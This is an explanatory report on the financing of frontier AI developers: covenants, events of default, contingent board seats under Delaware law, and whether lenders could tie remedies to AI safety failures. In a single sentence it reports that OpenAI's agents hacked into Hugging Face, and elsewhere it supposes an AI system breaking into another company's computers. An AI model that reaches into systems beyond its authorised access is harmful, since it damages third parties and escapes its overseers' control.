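# Board seats and default triggers in the financing of frontier AI developers

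## How frontier AI developers raise money and what a financing contract can control

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The main American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX, which owns xAI. They need chips, data centres and electricity, which can cost far more than a young company earns. The Tech Portal reported that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 September 2026 and commitments to buy or lease about $895.4 billion of goods and services, nearly all of it computing. Future sales will have to cover much of the difference, and investors and lenders will have to cover the rest.

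People who supply money on this scale negotiate its price, and they often also ask for rights that take effect only if a stated event occurs. These rights can include a seat on the board, immediate repayment of a whole loan, or the power to take over a contract or an asset. Financiers have long tied such rights to missed payments and low cash balances. Whether they could also tie them to a safety failure, such as an AI system breaking into another company's computers, depends on how ordinary financing contracts work.

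### What the company owes, and to whom

A common share gives its holder part ownership of the company. The company doesn't have to pay the holder a fixed sum or repay the investment by a set date. The holder receives dividends if the board declares them and, if the company closes or someone buys it, a share of whatever remains after everyone with a prior claim has been paid. The holder can also vote, mainly to elect the board. Voting power need not be proportional to investment. At Anthropic, for example, one special share that the founders hold jointly carries 50.1% of the vote.

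Holders of preferred shares are paid before holders of common shares. Alphabet, Google's parent, sold preferred shares in June 2026. According to ABC Money's *Alphabet Capital Raise Upsized to $84.75bn* (2026), each share pays a dividend of 6.25% a year on a liquidation preference of $1,000, the amount its holder collects before common shareholders get anything, and converts automatically into common stock in May 2029. Investors in private start-ups usually hold preferred shares too, but they negotiate the terms themselves and often get a veto over a sale of the company, or a board seat from the first day.

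A convertible note is a loan that the holder can exchange for shares on stated terms. Anthropic owed Amazon $6.2 billion on such notes at the end of June 2026 and had the option to borrow another $77 billion this way from Amazon, Broadcom and Google, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic mum on investment grade as it warns of more debt* (2026). Until conversion the holder has a creditor's remedies, but its interests can be much closer to a shareholder's. As Anthropic's valuation rose, so did the value of its notes and similar instruments, and accounting rules required it to record the increase as a $72.4 billion charge for the first half of 2026, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build* (2026) explains. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz advises readers to treat the notes as already converted. A holder of notes that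 have gained this much value would lose heavily by taking cash instead of shares, so its right to demand repayment is a weak threat.

Banks more often provide a revolving credit facility, a credit line that the company can draw, repay and draw again up to a limit. Anthropic's limit is $15 billion. NBC Los Angeles' *Anthropic closes $2.5 billion credit facility as Wall Street continues plunging money* notes that OpenAI announced a $4 billion line in October 2024. The banks earn interest and fees but have no vote. They influence the company through the promises it makes in the agreement. These promises can matter even when the company has borrowed nothing, because a company that breaks them usually cannot draw on the line.

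In much of the newer borrowing, a separate company takes on the debt instead of the developer. A special-purpose vehicle, a company created for one deal, borrows money, buys chips and rents them to the developer. The lenders rely on the rent and the chips for repayment. Two such deals for Anthropic came to $35 billion and $63 billion. Data centres are financed in a similar way. *Oracle rekindles the data center debt risks* (Peck, 2026) describes how the software company Oracle's promise to lease a site in New Mexico helped the site's developers borrow some $18 billion from about 20 banks. When Oracle gave notice in September 2026 that it might delay payment, investors briefly marked down other data-centre debt that depended on Oracle as a tenant.

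The order of payment matters most when there is too little money to pay everyone. Suppose that Fernhill, an invented AI developer, owes a bank $500 million and has issued preferred shares with a total liquidation preference of $150 million. If a buyer pays $700 million for the company, the bank gets $500 million, the preferred shareholders $150 million and the common shareholders $50 million. At a price of $600 million, the preferred shareholders get $100 million and the common shareholders nothing. The bank is repaid in full at either price, so it cares much less than the shareholders about whether Fernhill is worth $600 million or $6 billion, and a great deal about anything that could push the price below $500 million.

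### One loan, from promise to default

Fernhill's bank lent the $500 million for five years. Besides paying interest, Fernhill made two promises, called covenants, to send the bank its accounts every quarter and to keep at least $200 million in cash.

In March the cash balance falls to $170 million. Fernhill has broken a covenant, which is a default, but the agreement allows a 30-day cure period before the bank can act. If Fernhill finds $30 million in that time, the default is cured. Otherwise it becomes an event of default, and the bank can use its remedies. The most severe is acceleration, a demand for immediate repayment of the full $500 million, which Fernhill cannot meet with $170 million.

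So the bank will probably bargain. It might grant a waiver, agreeing not to use its remedies for the missed cash target, in return for a $1 million fee, a higher interest rate and a monthly report on spending. Fernhill also rents chips under a lease with a cross-default clause, which makes a default on the bank loan a default on the lease. The chip owner may then have remedies too, even though Fernhill has not missed a payment on the loan or the lease.

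### Boards and the duties of directors

A board of directors appoints and dismisses the chief executive, approves large commitments and new share issues, and oversees the managers who run the company from day to day. Under the law of Delaware, the US state where many large companies incorporate, directors owe duties of care and loyalty to the company and its shareholders. A director chosen by an investor owes the same duties and may not sacrifice the company's interests to that investor's. Lenders ordinarily have only the rights in their contract. If the company becomes insolvent, creditors can sue directors on the company's behalf, but the directors still owe no duties directly to the creditors.

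Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance the shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose stated in the company's charter and the interests of people whom its conduct materially affects. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating business are both public benefit corporations. This duty gives directors legal room to delay a profitable model for safety reasons. In Delaware, only shareholders above a certain holding can sue to enforce the duty, so outsiders have little power under it, and a lender that wants a say over safety has to write that into the loan agreement.

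### Why control should move when things go badly

An older theory explains debt by the cost of auditing the borrower. Goldstein's lecture notes, *Financial Contracting*, describe an investor who cannot see what a project earned without paying for an audit. The cheapest arrangement is a fixed repayment, with an audit only when the borrower pays less. But the threat of an audit is weak, because a borrower who is short can offer the fixed sum minus the cost of the audit, and the investor, who would be no better off after auditing, accepts.

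Later theorists shifted their attention from who gets the money to who makes the decisions. Contracts are incomplete because nobody can list every situation that may arise. *Financial Contracting* (Hart, 2001) gives the example of a computer maker and a software supplier who signed a contract in 1980 and could not have included a clause about the internet. They could still agree on who would decide when something unforeseen came up. Hart roughly summarizes corporate finance this way: shareholders have the right to decide while the company is solvent, and creditors acquire that right if it defaults.

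*An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting* (Aghion and Bolton, 1992) contains the standard model of this idea. An entrepreneur without money needs an investor. The investor cares only about cash, while the entrepreneur also values private benefits such as reputation and the satisfaction of running the project. In Hart's numerical version, the entrepreneur gets 10% of the cash and the investor 90%. Halfway through the project, someone must decide whether to continue or close it. Continuing gives the entrepreneur a private benefit worth $100 but brings in less cash than closing, by $200 in a bad state of the world and $80 in a mild one. The two parties are therefore better off in total if they close in the bad state and continue in the mild one.

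Neither party will do that if left in charge throughout. The entrepreneur bears a tenth of the losses, so he always continues, giving up $20 or $8 to keep his $100 private benefit. The investor bears nine-tenths of the losses and gets none of the private benefit, so she always closes. If the two states are equally likely, the joint gains compared with closing every time are as follows.

| Who decides | Bad state | Mild state | Average |
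|---|---|---|---|
| Entrepreneur always | Continues: −$100 | Continues: +$20 | −$40 |
| Investor always | Closes: $0 | Closes: $0 | $0 |
| Investor in the bad state, entrepreneur in the mild one | Closes: $0 | Continues: +$20 | +$10 |

The parties can sometimes bargain their way to the right decision. If the entrepreneur has control in the bad state, the investor can pay him between $80 and $180 to close. But that payment reduces her return, and if she expects to make it, she may not invest. If the investor has control in the mild state, the entrepreneur would have to pay her at least $72 to keep the project open, but he has no money, which is why he sought her investment. Shifting control according to the state avoids both problems.

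The shift must depend on an accurate signal that a court could verify. Suppose that the signal is wrong with the same probability in either state, and that the parties do not renegotiate. A false alarm then closes a project worth $20, and a missed alarm allows a loss of $100. With these numbers, the shift is no better than permanent investor control once the signal is wrong one time in six. A cash balance is easily accurate enough, but it is much less clear that a measure of AI safety would be.

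Venture capital contracts use non-financial triggers as well as financial ones. Hart reports a study by Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg of 213 venture capital investments, in which investors could take control of the votes or the board if earnings or net worth fell below a set level, and entrepreneurs could gain a larger share of the cash if regulators approved a drug. This suggests that a financing agreement for an AI developer could include a technical trigger, although a drug approval comes from a public agency with its own tests.

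The theory is less definite than the example suggests. A later paper, *An incomplete contracts approach to financial contracting: a comment*, shows that the main result about contingent control holds only under an additional condition. Hart points out that the model does not require control to pass to investors in bad times. Investors could instead take control in good times, since a brilliant founder might be the wrong person to run a successful company. He suspects that contracts avoid this arrangement because founders would work less hard if success meant losing their jobs.

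The model has a larger gap when applied to safety, because it includes only the gains and losses of the two contracting parties, and a dangerous AI system may do most of its harm to other people. An investor who takes control will close down a risky project if the risk threatens her money. But if she receives the profits while others bear the harm, giving her control could make the outcome worse.

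### How each developer pays for its work in late 2026

Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company and some existing shareholders sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion, and a private sale to companies including Microsoft and Nvidia brought the total to $107.3 billion, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). SpaceX, which had merged with xAI in February, listed on 12 June at $135 a share. It raised $75 billion, which rose to $85.7 billion after the banks used their option to sell extra shares, and then sold $25 billion of bonds the same month.

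OpenAI is still private. It reported a $122 billion funding round in March at a valuation of $852 billion (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) and is now seeking more at a reported pre-money valuation of $1.25 trillion (The Paypers, 2026). It had planned to list this year. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the listing, probably to 2027, after OpenAI's agents hacked into the software platform Hugging Face (WGCU, *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO*, 2026). A safety incident has therefore already changed one developer's fundraising timetable, with no default clause involved.

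Google and Meta fund AI development from the budgets of large, profitable groups. Alphabet reported $174 billion of operating cash flow for the year to March 2026 and had more than $100 billion of debt, according to Verdict's *Alphabet plans $80bn equity raise as Berkshire invests $10bn* (2026). This was not enough, and in June it arranged to sell up to $84.75 billion of new shares.

| Developer | Status | Main sources of money | Where an outside financier can ask for terms |
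|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Listed November 2026 | Share sales, convertible notes, bank credit, chip leases | Each new loan, note or lease |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Listed June 2026 | Share sales, bonds | New bonds and bank loans |
| OpenAI | Private, listing expected in 2027 | Private share sales, bank credit | Each funding round, and loans |
| Google | Part of Alphabet | Parent's cash, bonds and share sales | Only at the level of Alphabet |
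| Meta | Part of the listed group | Group's cash and bonds | Only at the level of the group |

Buyers of listed shares and bonds mostly take the terms on offer, whereas a bank, a chip lender or a large private investor can negotiate its own. That makes OpenAI's next funding round and Anthropic's chip leases more promising places for a new kind of clause than SpaceX's bonds. Anthropic's banks are in a weaker bargaining position, because the company has just raised over $100 billion and can turn down a lender with unusual demands. Alphabet's lenders have the least reason to ask for such a clause. They expect repayment from the whole group, including its advertising business, so a failure in one AI model would have to be enormous to put their money at risk.

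## How a default gives a lender power over a company

When Fernhill, the hypothetical AI developer, let its cash fall below $200 million, its bank came close to having the right to demand $500 million immediately. Banks seldom make that demand. Most of their influence comes from the concessions borrowers will make to avoid it. Several large studies have traced the effects of this influence, which range from smaller investment budgets to new chief executives.

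### From breach to remedy

A loan agreement lists its events of default, which usually include a missed payment, a broken covenant, a false statement to the lender, a default on other large debts, and insolvency. The time a borrower has to fix a breach, called the cure period, depends on the type of breach. A borrower that fails to repay principal on the due date usually gets no extra time, while one that is late with interest gets a few business days. For a broken promise to deliver accounts or maintain insurance, 30 days is common, and the period may start only when the lender gives notice. Many agreements allow no cure period for a failed financial test, because a company cannot change last quarter's figures. Fernhill's 30 days to restore its cash were generous by comparison.

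The lender usually learns of a breach from the borrower. Each quarter the chief financial officer signs a certificate stating that the company has kept its covenants, and a false certificate is a further default. Another covenant requires the company to report any default it knows about.

A lender's mildest remedy is to stop lending, which it can do before the cure period ends because a company drawing on a credit line must usually confirm each time that no default exists. After an event of default, lenders can also charge extra interest, commonly two percentage points. If the lender accelerates the loan and the company cannot pay, a secured lender can seize and sell the assets the company pledged, such as equipment, bank balances or money due from customers. If several banks share a loan, those holding more than half of it must usually agree before anyone accelerates it. If the borrower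 files for bankruptcy, the debt normally falls due automatically, but US law bars lenders from seizing assets without the court's permission.

Anthropic has agreed to a price increase of this kind in advance. It can pay some of its chip rent with up to $42 billion of convertible notes issued to the supplier, Broadcom. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that notes issued in normal conditions carry 9% interest and notes issued during a "Breach Period" carry 13%. Anthropic adds the interest to the debt every quarter instead of paying it in cash. *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* (UA.News, 2026) says the higher rate applies if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, and that the notes can then convert into shares at 85% of the market price. In one year a $1 billion note would grow to about $1.09 billion at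 the lower rate and $1.14 billion at the higher one. At the discounted price, $1 billion of notes would convert into shares worth about $1.18 billion. The two companies have little to bargain over because the contract fixes these penalties, whereas acceleration leaves almost everything open to bargaining.

### Why most breaches end in a bargain

Suppose Fernhill is worth $700 million as a going concern but would fetch only $520 million in a quick sale to repay the $500 million it owes the bank. The bank would be repaid in full, but the shareholders would get $20 million instead of $200 million. They would give up a great deal to avoid that, and the bank can credibly threaten to force a sale because it would lose nothing. If a quick sale would fetch only $400 million, the bank would lose $100 million by carrying out its threat, and Fernhill's managers would know it. A lender is therefore in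 the strongest position when its money is safe and the owners have a lot to lose.

The bank's power also depends on whether Fernhill can borrow elsewhere. If another bank would lend it $500 million, Fernhill can repay the first bank and ignore its demands. But a company that has just broken a covenant may struggle to find another lender.

Most borrowers in this position ask for a waiver. Besides a fee and a higher interest rate, the lender may want a smaller credit line, more security or tighter limits on spending. In Law Insider's *First Amendment to Credit Agreement and Waiver*, for example, the borrower asked its lenders to waive its defaults and amend the agreement after it had taken on debt that the agreement did not permit and failed to make certain subsidiaries guarantee the loan. A lender that isn't ready to settle can reserve its rights in a letter, which leaves the borrower under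 threat while they negotiate.

In these negotiations, a lender can raise matters that no covenant mentions. A bank can tell a company that it would grant a waiver more readily if the company hired a restructuring adviser, even though the bank has no power to dismiss the chief executive. *The Lost Promise of Private Ordering* (Hwang, Nili and McClane, 2024) quotes a research summary by the economists Yong Kyu Gam and Chunbo Liu, who write that creditors use the threat of acceleration to push for changes in borrowing, investment, governance and executive pay.

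### What companies do after a breach

Companies that break covenants are often in trouble, and companies in trouble cut spending even without pressure from a bank. Simply comparing companies that broke a covenant with companies that didn't would therefore not separate the effect of the bank's pressure from the effect of the trouble.

Sudheer Chava and Michael Roberts, in *How Does Financing Impact Investment?* (2008), separated them by looking closely at companies near the limit. Imagine one company with $201 million in cash and another with $199 million, both of which have promised to keep $200 million. Their businesses are probably in much the same condition, but only the second has given its bank the power to act. If investment declines smoothly as cash declines, financial weakness may explain it. If investment also drops suddenly at $200 million, the bank's new power is the more likely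 cause. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design, and its basic equation is:

investment = a + b × (1 if in breach, 0 if not) + f(distance from the limit) + other company characteristics

The smooth function f captures the gradual effect of financial weakness, and b measures the sudden drop.

Chava and Roberts applied the method to US public companies with covenants on net worth or on the current ratio, which is assets that should turn into cash within a year divided by debts due within a year. After a breach, a company's quarterly investment fell by about 1% of its capital stock, or about 13% of its earlier rate. The fall was mainly in companies where lenders had more reason to worry about how managers were using the money, which is consistent with lenders having intervened.

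Roberts and Amir Sufi found in *Control Rights and Capital Structure* (2009) that companies' net borrowing dropped sharply after a breach and stayed low, as lenders raised interest rates and reduced the credit available. The drop was largest where other sources of finance were expensive. Few borrowers changed lenders, despite the worse terms.

Breaches were common. Greg Nini, David Smith and Sufi examined the regulatory filings of US non-financial public companies from 1996 to 2008 for *Creditor Control Rights, Corporate Governance, and Firm Value* (2012). In any given year, between 10% and 20% of the companies reported breaking a financial covenant. Far fewer companies go bankrupt, so lenders were gaining bargaining power long before most of these borrowers stopped paying. After a breach, companies made fewer acquisitions, invested less, reduced their debt, paid less to shareholders and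 replaced their chief executives more often.

The amended loan agreements restricted the companies' decisions more tightly, which helps explain the changes in investment and borrowing. The restrictions explain the changes of chief executive less directly, and the three economists infer that lenders also used informal influence. Operating performance and share prices improved after the breaches, so on average the lenders' intervention seems to have helped shareholders too, although companies often recover somewhat after a very bad year even without intervention.

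Daniel Ferreira, Miguel Ferreira and Beatriz Mariano found in *Creditor Control Rights and Board Independence* (2018) that boards also change after a company breaches a loan covenant. The number of independent directors rose by about 24%, or roughly one more on a board that had four or five of them. Most of the new directors had links to creditors. Companies that made these appointments were more likely than other companies in breach to issue shares, reduce payouts, lower their operating risk and cut the chief executive's cash pay. The lenders generally secured the appointments by bargaining, without the contractual right to appoint someone that a contingent board seat would have given them.

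A study of patents is perhaps the most relevant to a company that depends on research. In *Banks' Interventions and Firms' Innovation* (2017), Yuqi Gu, Connie Mao and Xuan Tian found that companies produced fewer patents after a breach, with most of the decline in fields outside their core business, but the quality of their patents did not fall. A lender with similar influence over an AI developer might protect the models that earn money and cut everything else. The cuts could include safety research, since much of it brings in no revenue, although a lender that feared a costly accident might protect it too.

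The comparison around the limit depends on companies being unable to control precisely which side they fall on, but a finance chief who sees a breach coming may delay a purchase or bring forward a sale. Companies just inside the limit would then include those best at managing their reported figures. Roberts and Sufi, and later Nini, Smith and Sufi, worked from reported breaches without knowing each company's exact limit. They had to control for the accounting ratios that covenants typically use, so their comparison is looser than Chava and Roberts's.

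Even a perfect estimate would apply only to companies close to a covenant limit, not to those that cautiously stay far from one. These studies also measured what happened when lenders wanted their money back. They give good evidence that lenders can change a borrower's decisions, but almost none about whether a lender would use that power to protect anyone else.

### The legal risk of pressing too hard

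In 1977 Farah Manufacturing, a Texas clothing company, signed a $22 million loan agreement with three banks and an insurer. One clause made a change of chief executive a default if any two of the banks considered it adverse to their interests. William Farah, who had previously run the company, wanted his job back. The lenders opposed him, and their lawyer warned the board that they would declare a default if it chose him. The board appointed someone else, and the company did badly. Farah regained control the following year, and the company sued the lenders.

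In *State National Bank of El Paso v. Farah Manufacturing Co.* (1984), a Texas appeals court upheld findings of fraud, duress and interference in the company's affairs, and damages of more than $18 million. The main problem was the lenders' conduct rather than the default clause itself. They led the board to believe that they would declare a default when they had not decided to, so the warning was false. They also went beyond objecting to one candidate and pressed the board over who should run the company.

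Later courts have been more favorable to lenders. In *Kham & Nate's Shoes No. 2 v. First Bank of Whiting* (1990), a federal appeals court held that a bank may enforce the terms it negotiated even when this badly hurts the borrower. A lender that truthfully says it will use a right in its contract faces much less legal risk than Farah's lenders did. The risk grows as the lender moves from refusing a waiver to making management decisions. A bank that asked an AI developer for an independent safety test would take a much smaller risk than one that insisted on choosing the developer's safety chief.

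Bankruptcy law has a further penalty, equitable subordination, which moves a creditor's claim behind the claims of others. A court generally has to find that the creditor behaved inequitably and that this harmed other creditors or gave it an unfair advantage. For an ordinary bank, the conduct must be serious, such as fraud or taking control of the company and running it for the bank's benefit. Suppose Fernhill went bankrupt owing the bank $500 million and its suppliers $300 million, and its assets sold for $600 million. If the bank ranked first, it would recover its full $500 million and leave the suppliers $100 million. If a court moved the bank's whole claim behind theirs, the suppliers would recover their $300 million and the bank would lose $200 million. Courts are supposed to go only as far as needed to undo the harm, so the actual loss could be smaller.

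A lender can also seem to overreact while acting within its contract. In a March 2025 post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the law professor Steven Schwarcz points out that under most financing agreements, events of default include not only a failure to repay but also "secondary" defaults, which are relatively minor or technical breaches that don't involve repayment. The lender can then use the same severe remedies for either kind of breach, and Schwarcz asks whether their harshness should limit enforcement.

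American courts have often enforced such remedies as written. In *Graf v. Hope Building Corp.* (1930), a clerk's miscalculation left a borrower's interest payment about $400 short, and New York's highest court let the lender demand the whole mortgage of over $300,000. Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo dissented, arguing that a court of equity should not help a lender exploit a small mistake. A safety failure would often be a secondary default in Schwarcz's sense, because a company can have a serious accident with an AI model and still make every payment on time. A court that took Cardozo's view might hesitate to let a lender call in billions of dollars over such a default.

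Some financiers do want the harsh remedy. In 2017 the hedge fund Aurelius accused Windstream, an American telecoms company, of breaking a bond covenant two years earlier by selling and leasing back its network. Windstream had not missed a payment. A federal court ruled for the fund in February 2019, and Windstream filed for bankruptcy within two weeks. Aurelius reportedly also held credit derivatives that would pay out if Windstream defaulted. If so, it had a reason to refuse any compromise. A borrower that agrees to a vague or easily broken covenant risks having an investor like Aurelius buy the debt later.

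### Fewer covenants to break

Most studies of covenant breaches cover loans made before 2010. Since then, "covenant-lite" loans have become the norm among riskier corporate borrowers. These loans usually lack maintenance covenants, which require a company to pass a financial test every quarter. They still have incurrence covenants, which apply only when the company does something specific, such as borrowing more or paying a dividend. A company with such a loan can therefore decline for years without breaching a covenant, as long as it makes its loan payments and avoids the restricted actions.

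Hwang and colleagues collected and coded 7,638 corporate loan agreements from 2011 to 2021 by hand, because the commercial database researchers normally use had large gaps. For many types of covenant, it lacked information on at least 90% of loans above $100 million made since 2011. They found that governance covenants, such as those giving lenders the right to engage with the borrower's board, were disappearing along with financial ones. They call the resulting loans "gov-lite".

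The lawyers whom Hwang and colleagues interviewed linked both trends to regulation, the structure of the loan industry and the growth of lending outside banks. Competition makes it hard for any one lender to insist on an unpopular term, and a bank that plans to sell most of a loan has less reason to negotiate for rights it won't use. Hwang and colleagues regard the loss of governance terms as a problem for shareholders as well as lenders, and suggest that covenants could also serve social interests. Anyone who proposes a safety covenant is asking lenders to add a governance term in a market that has been removing such terms.

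The annual share of US public companies reporting a covenant breach also fell by nearly 70% between 1997 and 2016, according to *Losing Control?*, a study by Thomas Griffin, Nini and Smith. They attribute the fall to lenders becoming more willing to miss some early signs of trouble in return for fewer false alarms. Each false alarm takes up both sides' time and adds to their legal fees, and a safety test that often raised false alarms would probably meet the same resistance.

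Mitchell Berlin, Nini and Edison Yu showed in *Concentration of Control Rights in Leveraged Loan Syndicates* (2020) that riskier companies' revolving credit lines almost always kept financial covenants, even when the same companies' longer-term loans had none. The banks providing the credit line had the power to negotiate after a breach, and the other lenders relied on them to do it. If AI developers' debt follows this pattern, a safety covenant would be easiest to place in a credit line.

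### Anthropic's $15 billion credit line

Anthropic's credit line began in May 2025 as a $2.5 billion facility from seven banks, listed by NBC Los Angeles as Morgan Stanley, Barclays, Citibank, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan, Royal Bank of Canada and Mitsubishi UFJ. It had grown to about $3 billion by September 2026, when a group led by Morgan Stanley replaced it with the current five-year, $15 billion line. The banks do not seem to have had a strong bargaining position. During talks on the increase, Outlook Business' *Anthropic may expand credit facility beyond 10 bn ahead of IPO* cited a Bloomberg report that several banks were interested because they hoped for roles in the coming share sale, where the fees would be much larger.

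The banks did obtain security over assets, as well as guarantees, in which another company, typically a subsidiary, promises to pay if the borrower doesn't. Both end if at least two of the three main rating agencies (Moody's, S&P and Fitch) rate Anthropic investment grade, meaning BBB- or higher. The interest margin also depends on the rating. According to The Business Times, it is 0.75 percentage points over a benchmark rate for a company rated A and 1.25 points for one rated BBB-. If Anthropic borrowed the full amount available, the difference would be $75 million a year.

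The banks probably still have their security. None of the three agencies had published a rating by the time Anthropic filed its prospectus in October. After the November listing, bond managers expected all three to rate the company in the double-B range, one or two notches below investment grade, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s $900 billion AI spending plan raises junk bond fears* (2026). A smaller agency, KBRA, had already given Anthropic BB+. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's Potential Bond Issues May Be Rated Junk Despite $1.1 Trillion Valuation* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, hopes the company will reach investment grade. If it does, the banks will lose their security because the company looks safe to lend to, even if its models have become more dangerous.

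Anthropic filed the credit agreement as an exhibit to its prospectus. The Business Times' account of the credit line describes its security and price but not the covenants the banks obtained. Strong borrowers can sometimes avoid financial covenants. The chip designer AMD's unsecured 2026 credit agreement has none, though it contains other covenants and events of default. A company rated double-B would more often have to accept a financial covenant.

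Anthropic's position is very different from Fernhill's. Whatever it promised its banks, they can do little at present if it breaks those promises, because it had apparently drawn little or nothing from its $15 billion credit line at the end of September. It reported $146.6 billion of liquidity on that date, including available bank credit. Subtracting its $131.8 billion of cash and short-term investments leaves $14.8 billion, almost the full amount of the line.

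| Remedy | Fernhill: owes $500 million, holds $170 million in cash | Anthropic: owes little or nothing on its line, holds over $130 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Stop lending | Bank has already lent the full amount | Company loses about a tenth of its liquidity |
| Add two points of interest | $10 million a year | Close to zero |
| Accelerate | Company cannot pay | Little or nothing to repay |
| Enforce security | Bank can sell any pledged assets | Little or no debt to recover |

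Waiver fees and extra interest would not trouble Anthropic much either. Muppidi and Hirsch report in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* that its cash earned more than $1 billion of interest in the first half of 2026. AMD's agreement allows AMD to give up unused credit without penalty, which is a common term. If Anthropic has the same right, it could also respond to an unwelcome demand by cancelling an undrawn credit line, which would end the covenants.

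The credit line could matter more if a cross-default clause meant that an event of default on it also put Anthropic's chip leases into default. Those leases support tens of billions of dollars of other companies' debt, so this would be serious even if Anthropic owed its banks nothing. Companies often negotiate to limit such clauses to unpaid debts above a certain size, which would exclude an undrawn line.

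The banks could gain bargaining power before the agreement ends in 2031. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic has committed to spend about $447.5 billion through 2030, with nearly $70 billion payable over the next 12 months. Many of these costs are fixed, but much of the company's revenue depends on how much customers use its models. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that slower growth could strain liquidity and increase the risk of defaults under its financing agreements, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. If Anthropic ran down its cash and drew the full $15 billion, its banks would have a credible threat to bargain with, but with that much at risk they would also have an obvious reason to put repayment ahead of any other demand.

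## Board seats that investors gain after a default

Lenders that brought new directors onto boards after covenant breaches mostly did so by bargaining. An investor can also negotiate in advance the right to appoint a director if a stated event occurs. The trigger for such a contingent board seat has traditionally been a run of missed dividends.

Anthropic is a Delaware corporation, as is OpenAI's operating business, so Delaware law determines how either could grant investors a right to board seats after a default. SpaceX moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024.

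### Where to write the right down

The safest place to put investors' right to a board seat after a default is the charter, the founding document that a company files with the state. Section 141(d) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* allows a charter to give the holders of any class of shares "the right to elect 1 or more directors". The class votes separately, so other shareholders cannot outvote it. Only that class can remove its director without cause. If someone else claims the seat, any shareholder can ask Delaware's Court of Chancery to decide who holds it.

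An investor's right to a board seat can be written to take effect only after a specified event. Section 151(a) of the Delaware Code allows a class's voting powers to depend on facts outside the charter, including "a determination or action by any person or body", as long as the charter clearly explains how those facts affect the votes. Missed dividends are a simple trigger. A charter could also give preferred shareholders a board seat if a named outside laboratory found that an AI model had failed a specified test. Delaware law therefore seems to allow a seat triggered by a safety failure, although someone would still have to define the failure.

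Lenders usually own no shares, but Section 221 of the Delaware Code lets a charter give bondholders and holders of similar debt "the power to vote in respect to the corporate affairs and management" of the company, along with a shareholder's right to inspect its records. Lenders rarely ask for these rights. Shareholders would have to approve the change to the charter, and a lender that votes on how to run a company comes closer to the kind of control that can put its claim behind those of other creditors if the company goes bankrupt.

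An investor can sign a contract with the company instead of seeking a charter amendment. Section 122(18) of the Delaware Code allows a company to "make contracts with 1 or more current or prospective stockholders" in which it promises to take certain actions, to avoid others, or to get someone's consent before acting. Fernhill could promise that, after a default, it will enlarge its board and nominate the investor's candidate. A bank that will never own shares falls outside this section, but a holder of convertible notes has a good argument that it is a prospective stockholder.

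A contract protects an investor's right to a board seat less than a charter does. A court will not enforce a contract term that conflicts with the charter, or one that would be unlawful if it were in the charter. Shareholders could also vote against the investor's candidate, leaving the investor without a seat even though Fernhill had kept its promise to nominate them.

### The Moelis case

Delaware's legislature added section 122(18) in 2024 because of a lawsuit over the investment bank Moelis & Company. When the bank went public in 2014, its founder, Ken Moelis, had 96.8% of the votes, according to InvestmentNews' *Delaware court kills pension fund's nine-year challenge to Moelis & Company control* (2026). An agreement also required the board to get his consent for many major decisions. A pension fund that had bought shares later in 2014 sued in March 2023, arguing that a private agreement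 could not take so much authority away from the board. It relied on section 141(a), which puts a company's business under the direction of its board unless the law or the charter provides otherwise.

The Court of Chancery largely agreed in February 2024. It struck down the consent requirements but let the founder keep his rights to name board candidates and require the company to nominate them. The company could not bind its directors by contract to recommend those candidates to shareholders, appoint them to vacancies or give them committee seats. Many companies backed by venture capital or private equity had similar agreements, and within months the legislature passed section 122(18) to protect them. The new section did not apply to lawsuits already under way, so the Moelis case continued under the old law.

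The Delaware Supreme Court reversed the decision on 20 January 2026. The justices unanimously held that the disputed terms were voidable rather than void, so a challenger could lose the right to object by waiting (Rappaport, Lindemuth and Shapiro, 2026, *How Del. High Court's Moelis Reversal Fits Into DExit Debate*). The fund had waited nearly nine years, and the justices applied laches, a doctrine that bars claims brought after an unreasonable delay.

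Ken Moelis won, but Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery's Ruling in Moelis* (2026) notes that the court did not decide whether the terms of his agreement were valid or address the substance of the 2024 amendment. An investor negotiating with Anthropic or OpenAI today would rely on section 122(18), and the ruling gives little guidance on how far that section reaches. An investor who wants certainty about a board seat still has good reason to insist that it be written into the charter.

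### Two directors after six missed dividends

A board can usually decide not to pay a preferred dividend, and the holders cannot respond by demanding their investment back, so they often bargain for voting rights instead. Under the New York Stock Exchange's Listed Company Manual, once a company has missed the equivalent of six quarterly dividends on listed preferred shares, whether or not in a row, the holders must have the right to elect at least two directors.

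Suppose that Fernhill's $150 million of preferred shares carry a dividend of 8% a year, or $3 million a quarter, and that Fernhill has seven directors. The dividends are cumulative, meaning that Fernhill continues to owe any that it misses. Under typical terms, this is what happens if it stops paying:

| Stage | Unpaid dividends | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| First missed dividend | $3 million | Fernhill may not pay dividends on common shares |
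| Fifth missed dividend | $15 million | Preferred shareholders still have no seat |
| Sixth missed dividend | $18 million | Board grows from seven seats to nine |
| Next annual meeting, or an earlier special meeting | $18 million or more | Preferred shareholders elect two directors |
| Fernhill pays everything it owes | None | Both directors leave at once and the board returns to seven |

Adding seats lets investors join the board without an existing director being dismissed or resigning. The charter should make the increase automatic, since a hostile board could otherwise refuse to add the seats. If Fernhill later missed another six dividends, the investors would regain their right to the seats.

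Some preferred shares have non-cumulative dividends, which holders lose if the company does not pay them. For these shares, the exchange requires the extra directors to stay until the company has paid dividends regularly for at least a year. With such shares, Fernhill could remove the extra directors by paying four dividends, or $12 million, without making up the $18 million it had missed.

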